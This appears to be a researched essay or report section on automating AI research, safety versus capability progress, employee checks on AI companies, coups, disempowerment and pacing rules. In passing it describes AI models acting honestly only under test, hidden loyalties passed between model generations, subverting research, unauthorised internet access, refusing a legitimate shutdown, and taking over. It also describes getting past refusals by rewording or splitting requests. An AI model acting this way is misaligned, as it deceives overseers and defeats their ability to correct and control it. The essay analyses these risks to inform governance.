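Even if automation makes safety research faster, it may speed up the rest of AI research more. Lermen argues that capability research is easier to automate because it has clear scores. A program passes its tests or fails, and a model cannot fake the ability to solve a hard problem. But a model could behave honestly during an honesty test and differently afterwards. Developers also have to decide what counts as good behaviour, including what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

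Chen and colleagues' results weaken this argument by showing that researchers can turn some parts of alignment into problems whose solutions can be scored. But Chen and colleagues expect that safety research may progress more slowly. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would take many long trials to study, and a rare or unknown failure may have no test at all. The *TASTE* results suggest that models also remain poor at judging which safety proposals are promising.

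If automation speeds up other research more than safety research, a company can compensate by giving safety a larger share of its research compute. In a hypothetical example, safety gets 10% of the compute and other research gets 90%. Automation then makes safety research twice as productive and other research four times as productive. The ratio of safety output to other output falls by half, from 10:90 to 20:360. To restore the old ratio, the company would have to raise safety's share to about 18%. Its other research would then run about 9% slower than if safety's share had stayed at 10%.

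Safety's share of research compute at Anthropic, or any other company, is not enough on its own to show whether safety work is keeping up. With a 10% share, it could be keeping up or falling behind, depending on how much automation has sped up safety work and other research. Companies also have to decide what counts as safety work, since training a model to report its tests truthfully makes it both safer and a better product. Even keeping the old ratio of safety work to other research may not be enough if each new model needs more checking than the one before.

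Computing power cannot replace people's judgement about the results. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. Human reviewers would have to rely on summaries written by other models, so the safety of the process would depend on already having a trustworthy model.

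### Could progress outrun the checks?

The pressure on safety research would be greatest in an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that this could happen through better software alone, without more computer chips. Their colleagues on the paper include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

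Their argument starts with the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

The loop speeds up only if new ideas do not become hard to find too quickly. The paper captures this with r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient allows twice as much research on the same chips. In a simple version of this model, each doubling of efficiency takes

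2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer than the last and progress slows down. If r is 1.5, each takes about 21% less time. For example, if the first doubling took four months, the first ten would take about 17 months instead of 40, and the next would take only 12 days.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Lermen uses a simpler model in which the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability, so capability doubles at regular intervals, as it does when r is 1.

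Both calculations leave out obstacles that could stop the acceleration. If experiments need proportionally more chips as frontier training runs grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however quickly agents write the code. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and data from the internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss all these obstacles and consider the evidence mixed. The estimates of r come from research done mainly by people, so they may not hold for millions of AI researchers, who might duplicate each other's work.

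People could lose control even without an explosion. In the example, flaws passed from A to C because the checks were poor, which could happen over ten years as well as over one. But speed makes checking harder. If a company needs six weeks to test a new model and its successor is ready after five, the company must either wait or let an untested model help build the next one, and competition would encourage it not to wait. Besides limiting progress, slow training runs would help safety by giving people time to test the previous model.

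AI could also shorten testing. If automated researchers cut it from six weeks to three days without missing more flaws, building each generation faster would not have to be more dangerous. The danger depends on whether testing speeds up as much as building does, and so far there is much better evidence about the speed of building.

### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reasons were that it would amplify other dangers and that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

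Many participants were nevertheless sceptical about an explosion. In 16 interviews, participants described technical obstacles to very rapid growth, such as a shortage of computing power or good data. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly expected to reach automated research through a series of ordinary improvements. Academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough, and most of the participants who expressed little concern were academics. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field.

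Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had seen models overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember earlier promises about AI that were not fulfilled. One said that people who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. Company researchers themselves said that strong believers in rapid progress often leave academia for the leading companies.

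The figure of 20 out of 25 describes the people interviewed, not AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through publications or workshops on related topics. The reasons participants gave are therefore more useful than the totals.

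The interviews also took place before most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. That acceleration fits the steady improvement that the company researchers expected. But the evidence for it comes largely from well-specified tasks, so it does not resolve the academics' main doubt, which was whether AI could produce the ideas that make a new task worth specifying.

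## Do fewer employees mean weaker checks on an AI company?

Even if AI systems do exactly what people tell them, it matters who gives the orders. An AI company's leaders have always needed employees to carry out their plans, and employees can refuse, resign, warn outsiders or leak documents. If AI systems do more of the work, the company needs fewer employees, so fewer people are in a position to stop the leaders.

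Suppose a chief executive wants to hide a failed safety test and release the model anyway. Forty people know about the test because they designed it, ran it or reviewed the report. If each has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If AI agents do most of this work and only four people know, the chance falls to about 19%.

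| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of speaking up | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 59% |

A leader who needs only four people can also pick the four most loyal. If each independently had a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance of exposure would be about 4%. In practice, employees influence each other, so a single resignation may prompt ten more people to resign, or a dismissal may scare a whole office into silence.

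A single employee can expose a plan by leaking it, but stopping work requires enough employees whom the company can't easily replace. Automation may temporarily give more leverage to the few who do tasks that AI still can't. One person with access to the agents' records could also leak information that used to be spread among forty people. Employees lose the leverage once AI can do the remaining tasks, and they lose the ability to leak the records if the company restricts who may read them.

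### Google's two military contracts

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in 20, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, then published principles ruling out building AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

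A similar letter failed in 2026. On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed. The employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

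The Next Web reports that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose". Its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are only advisory. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, compared supplying AI agents on such terms to handing over a powerful tool while "giving up on any kind of control on its usage".

Only about one in 300 employees signed the letter, a much smaller share than in 2018. Google also had more to lose by refusing. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone, according to The Next Web. Nothing suggests that Google ignored the letter because AI could replace the people who signed it, so the case is better evidence of the limits of staff pressure than of the effects of automation. A formal internal ethics review had achieved more two months earlier, when it was followed by Google's exit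 from a $100 million drone swarm contest.

### OpenAI's employees and its leaders

OpenAI's employees showed much greater power in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had at first supported the dismissal, also signed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

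Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a brain drain with ending the crisis. The threat was credible because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Without its researchers, the company would have kept its existing models but had almost nobody to build the next ones. A board with an automated research workforce could have let the employees leave.

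But the board was supposed to be a check on the chief executive. The employees overruled it although they knew little about its reasons, and many had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. If AI had been doing their work, the employees would have had less power and the board more. The effect of displacement on a company's checks therefore depends partly on who commands the AI systems.

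In 2026, OpenAI employees objected to a political donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The couple had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums) that backs pro-AI candidates, and the fund expected another $25 million from them. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI to clarify its links to the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told employees that the fund had become a distraction and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", as quoted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

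*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees, but the second payment was already late by the May meeting, so Brockman may have had doubts before then. The fund also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the employees changed Brockman's behaviour more than the fund's prospects.

OpenAI's employees had less success in protecting colleagues who worked with outsiders. The company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within the company's norms at the time. They deny leaking to the press and warn that colleagues no longer know which contacts with outside experts could get them fired. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI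 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The letter gives only the researchers' side, but dismissals can discourage others from speaking up whether or not the company had good grounds.

These cases show that leaders sometimes give in when they depend on their employees, but they don't yet show that automation has reduced this dependence. The well-known disputes are also a poor sample, since the news rarely covers plans that managers drop because they expect their team to object.

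### A small group with an AI workforce

Coups usually need many participants, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a head of government or of a company could replace people, including soldiers, with AI systems trained to obey that leader even when an order is illegal.

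The loyalty could also be secret. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, an engineer might train A to favour the engineer's interests and to hide this in tests. If A then helps build B, and B helps build C, the loyalty could reach a model that the government buys for its own offices. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers on a scale nobody else could match.

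*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without proper oversight, they could start using the system for their own ends. The paper adds that an AI company might acquire abilities usually associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have.

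Chan and colleagues make a more modest claim that doesn't assume anyone is plotting. If automation leaves a company with far fewer researchers, decisions about building and releasing dangerous systems could fall to "a handful of humans" with few checks on them. Even if those people mean well, they could make a bad decision that a larger staff would have challenged.

Power gained with AI might also last longer than power that depends on human supporters, who grow old, quarrel and change their minds. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies of it.

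Such a coup would face several obstacles. The plotters would still need the country's police, courts and army to obey or stand aside, since automating a company's research does not automate those institutions. A rival company or state with a similar system could resist. AI surveillance might help a government find the plotters, though it might also help them find their opponents. The plotters would also have to trust their own AI completely, having got rid of the people who might have noticed if it had aims of its own. If it did, the attempted takeover could end with humans losing control to the AI.

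No one has carried out such a coup, and today's systems could not run one alone. Even at Anthropic, people were involved in all of the measured research in August 2026. The argument is that such a coup could become possible if AI can work without people before other safeguards are in place.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from a company to a whole society, without assuming a plot or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. It starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly serve people, though imperfectly. This is partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human labour. A government that needs skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers has a reason to provide schools and political rights, even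 if it cares little about its citizens.

If AI replaces human labour, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, for example, can neglect its citizens' education without losing revenue. People also lose some of their power to put deliberate pressure on institutions, since a strike doesn't disrupt an employer that no longer needs the workers. AI may also be more effective than people at pursuing harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as making entertainment addictive.

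Kulveit and colleagues then argue that trouble in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, which can win them laws and public support that let them replace more people. A company or country that holds back falls behind those that don't. If this continues, people eventually cannot direct resources or influence important outcomes, and in the worst case cannot secure food and shelter.

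People could lose influence long before they became poor. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. At that share, workers in an economy that produces 100 units earn 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and their share falls to 6%, they still earn 60. They can buy as much as before if prices hold, but because they now receive 6% of the economy's income instead of 60%, producers have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

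Workers may get little warning from their wages that they are losing bargaining power. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over all of them. A country could therefore grow more prosperous for years while moving towards a point where its workers have little left to bargain with. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) accept the basic argument and think that workers' loss of agency and dignity may be the greatest immediate risk from AI.

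### Would votes, ownership and law be enough?

Machines can't vote or, under present law, own property. People could therefore vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. In the economy of 1,000 units, restoring workers' old 60% share would take a transfer of 540, more than half of everything produced. A rich society could afford this, but people would depend on the government for nine-tenths of their income, and on elections to hold the government accountable.

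People can keep political influence after they stop working. Governments in many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because they vote in large numbers. But these governments still depend on workers, who may support this spending because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway also stayed democratic after oil made its government rich, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. In several other oil states, rulers have used the money to avoid answering to taxpayers. Votes seem to protect people best where strong institutions exist before the new wealth arrives.

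Ownership protects only people who own enough. If a thousand families hold most of the shares in AI companies, control stays with humans but excludes most people. Kulveit and colleagues add that even owners may lose influence if AI makes too many business decisions too quickly for anyone to follow. An owner who has the legal right to overrule the system but never knows when to use it is in the same position as the managers who relied on model C's summaries.

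In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection, that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. The scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. Even before powerful AI exists, the expectation of it could cause conflict that changes its course.

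This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. Workers inside AI companies have already resisted, for example with the petition against Meta's recording programme. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely but doesn't show that it would succeed, and the Google letter of 2026 is a reminder that it may fail. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them, as when they bargain over their own replacement, so a movement that waits for mass unemployment may start too late.

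### Could AI systems refuse harmful orders?

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons. A model that refused to falsify safety tests or help with a coup could replace part of the check that employees provide. It might even be a stronger check, because a leader could replace engineers who refused, whereas every copy of the model would refuse.

The leader might change the model instead. Whoever controls the weights can retrain the model until it complies, or go back to an earlier version that wasn't trained to refuse. A large customer may also get the model changed. Google's contract lets the Pentagon ask for changes to the safety settings of the models it uses.

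A leader may also get a model to comply by asking repeatedly. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of success, trying 100 versions gives a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Splitting the plan into harmless-looking tasks could work even better. A person who refused the first request would remember it and might warn others, but a new copy of the model has no record of earlier attempts unless someone provides one.

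A model could report suspicious requests to a board or regulator, but it might mistake an ordinary security exercise for a crime and send confidential data to outsiders. A model that decides which of its owners' orders are legitimate could also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model to refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing but never to resist correction. This protects against a leader who gives bad orders, but a leader who controls retraining could train the refusal out of the model.

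### Employees are not the only check

Employees can be wrong about what serves the public interest. Nobody elected them, many own shares, and they often disagree. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews. Some employees wanted to halt all training of new models, while others believed that people would always be able to control the models. Both groups cannot be right, and giving in to the louder one would not necessarily make a company safer.

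Employees and leaders also sometimes want the same thing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. According to the statement, competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. More defiance from employees would not solve that problem unless they could act across companies.

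Boards, courts and regulators can overrule a chief executive without a mass resignation, and they have legal duties that employees lack. But they can act only on what they know, and they learn much of it from employees. Korbak and colleagues argued that safety employees see risks before anyone else, so they addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to come forward, but they can't help if no employee knows what the AI agents are doing.

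Overseers could partly make up for this by reading the agents' records themselves. Having forty employees who each saw part of a failed safety test would then matter less, because people the chief executive did not choose could read the complete record. The overseers would still need enough expertise to recognise a falsified result, and most people with that expertise now work for the companies they would be checking.

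## Which rules and agreements could govern the handover?

Labour law protects some employees when AI replaces them, but it rarely gives them a say over a system they helped to train. Rules for keeping control of automated AI research are newer, and most are voluntary or still proposals. Lawmakers have mostly treated the two subjects separately, although laying off AI researchers also leaves fewer people to check the models.

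### Can an employer dismiss someone because AI does the job?

In China, two recent decisions favored the employee. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes one involving Zhou, who joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out illegal or private content for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When language models took over the job, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, so the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan, roughly a year's pay.

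Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances", usually something like a merger or relocation, makes it impossible to perform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that the company's reasons did not qualify, noting that they did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties" (quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026). The court also found that offering another post with a 40% pay cut was not reasonable.

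The other decision came from a Beijing arbitration panel, in the case of a map data collector. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the panel treated the switch to AI as the company's deliberate choice, not an unforeseeable event. By dismissing the worker, the company had shifted the risk of that choice to an employee.

Neither decision bans automation. A company in financial trouble might still have lawful grounds for dismissal, and one that offers a similar job at similar pay would have a stronger case than Zhou's employer. Zhou was seeking more compensation, so the ruling mainly makes replacement more expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that the court went further in a separate statement, saying that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss employees or cut their pay because of technological progress.

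Zhou's work was close to training a model, since he checked what the models produced. But the reported reasoning does not depend on this, and the ruling gave him no claim on the system. The ruling also offers little to contractors without an employment contract, and nothing to a graduate the company never hires. A similar rule in the United States would miss much of the displacement there, because employers have mostly cut back on hiring young workers. Such a rule might also make employers more reluctant to hire, since new employees would be harder to dismiss.

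### Unions, consultation and disclosure

Unions can bargain over AI training. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train models on scripts, so the guild reserved the right to argue that this was prohibited. The contract covered writers working for the studios, including those whose scripts were already in training data, but it did not bind the technology companies that had used those scripts.

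The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a clearer rule in its contract the same year. Studios had to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and pay to use it. Office workers could seek similar terms for AI replicas like those some Chinese employers have built from staff messages.

Freelance trainers have a harder time bargaining collectively. US antitrust law exempts employees' unions, but independent contractors who agree on a common price can face accusations of price-fixing. The contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers may therefore be unable to use the collective ownership that Cullen, Li and Li favour, unless they can show that they are legally employees.

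European law gives employees a say earlier. A 2002 European Union directive requires employers with at least 50 employees, or at least 20 at one site, depending on the country, to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Another requires consultation before collective redundancies. In Germany, an employer also needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, which would probably include a recording programme like Meta's.

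These duties apply to employees who train a system as well as to those it displaces. Consultation can take place before the training, while the company still needs the workers' knowledge. But it usually gives workers no veto over automation, and it often leaves out freelancers.

US rules focus on notice of layoffs. Federal law requires most employers with at least 100 employees to announce mass layoffs and plant closures 60 days ahead, but not to state whether AI was a cause. In 2025, New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices, and no employer answered yes in the early months. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs and jobs left unfilled because of AI.

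The bill's approach would cover more of the displacement happening now, though employers would still have to judge the cause themselves. An employee who trained the system would get the same notice as everyone else and no payment for the training. A contractor whose project ends would usually get no notice.

### Fourteen indicators and no agreed limit

Control measures depend on knowing how far automation has gone. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators covering the extent of automation, its effect on progress and its effect on oversight. Some come from experiments and staff surveys, and others from a company's own records. The table lists six of them.

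| Indicator | What a change could show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | More depends on AI advice | Staff may understate AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | People are reviewing more or less | An hour of review may be careful or careless |
| AI attempts to subvert research | The work needs more oversight | Better monitoring finds more attempts |
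| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer people can check the work | Headcount may grow until automation is almost complete |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Chip prices also change |
| Actions agents may take without approval | Agents have more authority | Permission does not show how often they use it |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track most of these internally. Governments could collect the more sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources.

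The indicators have no set limits. Bodkin and colleagues ask "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which values of its published automation measures would make it slow down. If AI leads 60% of research at a company where people carefully review everything important, and 30% at another where hardly anyone does, a 50% limit would stop only the safer company.

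A limit can also discourage honest measurement. If a company has to pause after finding ten attempts at subversion, it has a reason not to look for them. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues also warned that the more precise such a limit is, the less it relates to the danger itself.

Even a sensible limit may be hard to apply. Anthropic's warning threshold is progress at twice the earlier rate, but METR's estimate ran from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that includes the threshold. It could be more useful for an indicator to trigger an outside investigation than an automatic halt. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in major decisions while the number of defects in its work rises, a combination they consider worrying.

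### Human approval

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

A company can prove that someone approved a change by keeping a record. This costs little, and the company has almost no reason to cheat because complying doesn't slow it down. Anthropic could arguably have complied with an approval rule in August 2026, since people were involved in all of its measured research, even though Claude led about a quarter of it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing unless the person understands the work. Requiring that understanding would make the rule much more useful, but also more expensive and harder to verify.

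### Limits on chips and on new models

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers more restrictive rules, which Lifland and colleagues drafted in less than a week in August 2026. They suggest that the US government might begin with a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to serve customers, and then replace the pause with limits on computing power or on the models that do AI research.

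Under the computing limits, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and now uses 50,000 for capability research. The limits would cut that to 5,000. By Tadepalli's formula, a tenfold cut in experiment chips would slow progress in methods to about 35% of its former speed. If AI agents did all the research and ran on the same chips, their labour would also fall tenfold, and progress would slow to 10%.

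Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. A company that used the chips reserved for safety work to improve its models would therefore help its competitors too. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. A company could also cheat by paying a customer to generate training data on the chips reserved for customers. The proposal would ban companies from buying such data or training on their customers' data.

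An alternative rule would allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research. If a company finishes a model every three months, the model helping with research would be three generations behind the newest. This would delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage its successor. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research might accept the rule, because if they are right, it would barely slow research.

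The delay would be harder to verify than the computing limits. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and an engineer who asks the newest model for one good idea might leave little evidence. The temptation to break the delay would also be greatest when a new model was much better than the old ones.

AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a set level, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% in 17 months (1 − 0.99^51). AI Futures Project calls this level enormously high, but its example assumes a 75% chance of an AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. Nobody could check the assessors' estimates against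 past cases, so companies would press for lower ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

All these rules would reduce US companies' lead over China. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced. This is plausible while Chinese companies depend on American advances, but slower American progress would not restrain a Chinese company that could make the same advances alone.

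### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, coordinating standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreements with other governments. He argued that another year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

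Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing development. This is a reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits, though it does not make slower development a bad idea.

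In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a law that would set a speed limit and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic adopted a small version of the limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

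Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the measures to cost much, though other news may have affected the share price.

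Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He imagines that dangerous abilities are six model generations away, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days. They might add less, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait could still help if the company used the time to test the new model before relying on it, but two weeks may be too short to find a flaw that appears only in long projects. A company could also use an unfinished version for research unless the rule covers models still in training.

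### Could rivals trust each other to pause?

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic admits that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company could take the lead by secretly continuing.

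A company tempted to cheat would weigh the gain against the chance of detection. Let G be the gain from continuing in secret, L the penalty if others find out, and p the chance that they do. If a company that gets caught also loses the gain, cheating pays only when

(1 − p) × G > p × L,

so p must be at least G/(G + L) to deter it. For a gain of $100 billion and a penalty of $25 billion, the chance of detection must be at least 80%. If the penalty is $300 billion, 25% is enough. Lifland and colleagues similarly suggest that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify limits on computing power if the government threatens harsh penalties.

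But automation can weaken this form of verification. In the earlier example, the chance that someone would expose a secret fell from 87% with 40 employees to 19% with four. Under either penalty, 40 employees would be enough to deter cheating, but four would not. Foreign inspectors could monitor data centres and agents' records instead, but a country would have to give them access to some of its most valuable technology.

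An international agreement would also need a penalty that one government could impose on another. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their talks on AI to develop safety guidelines and prepare verification measures. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could build some trust, but it would not let either country verify a pause.

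A company can pause alone without any of this, but its rivals could then overtake it. Voluntary safety promises are weakest when keeping them would mean falling behind. Anthropic used to promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 because its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, believed stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

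### What companies have adopted

Embedded evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. Their job is to verify the company's commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them, while Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave. METR's autumn study showed how much such access can reveal, but also that the company can still black out much of the evidence before publication.

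OpenAI has promised similar access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) also described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Its frontier training no longer has live internet access. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

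A halt system addresses one part of loss of control by letting people stop an AI system they already know is dangerous, but it doesn't help them notice the danger sooner. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of the times its models accessed the internet without authorisation. A safety case could help earlier, because the company has to explain in advance why it expects no such failure, but its value depends on who reviews it and whether they can refuse approval.

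OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause showed that a leading company can stop for 11 days while competing with rivals. It is weaker evidence that a company could sustain a long pause, because rivals have little time to pull ahead in 11 days and OpenAI chose when to resume.

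Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may spread useful habits to companies that lacked them, but because it is voluntary, companies have little reason to keep to it once it conflicts with their interests.

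### When does a joint slowdown break antitrust law?

Companies that slow down together may break the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf.

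Under US antitrust law, competitors may generally make the same decision independently but may not agree to restrict what they offer customers. Several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement. A signed pact to delay new models would be much stronger evidence, but companies would need something like it to make a joint pause verifiable.

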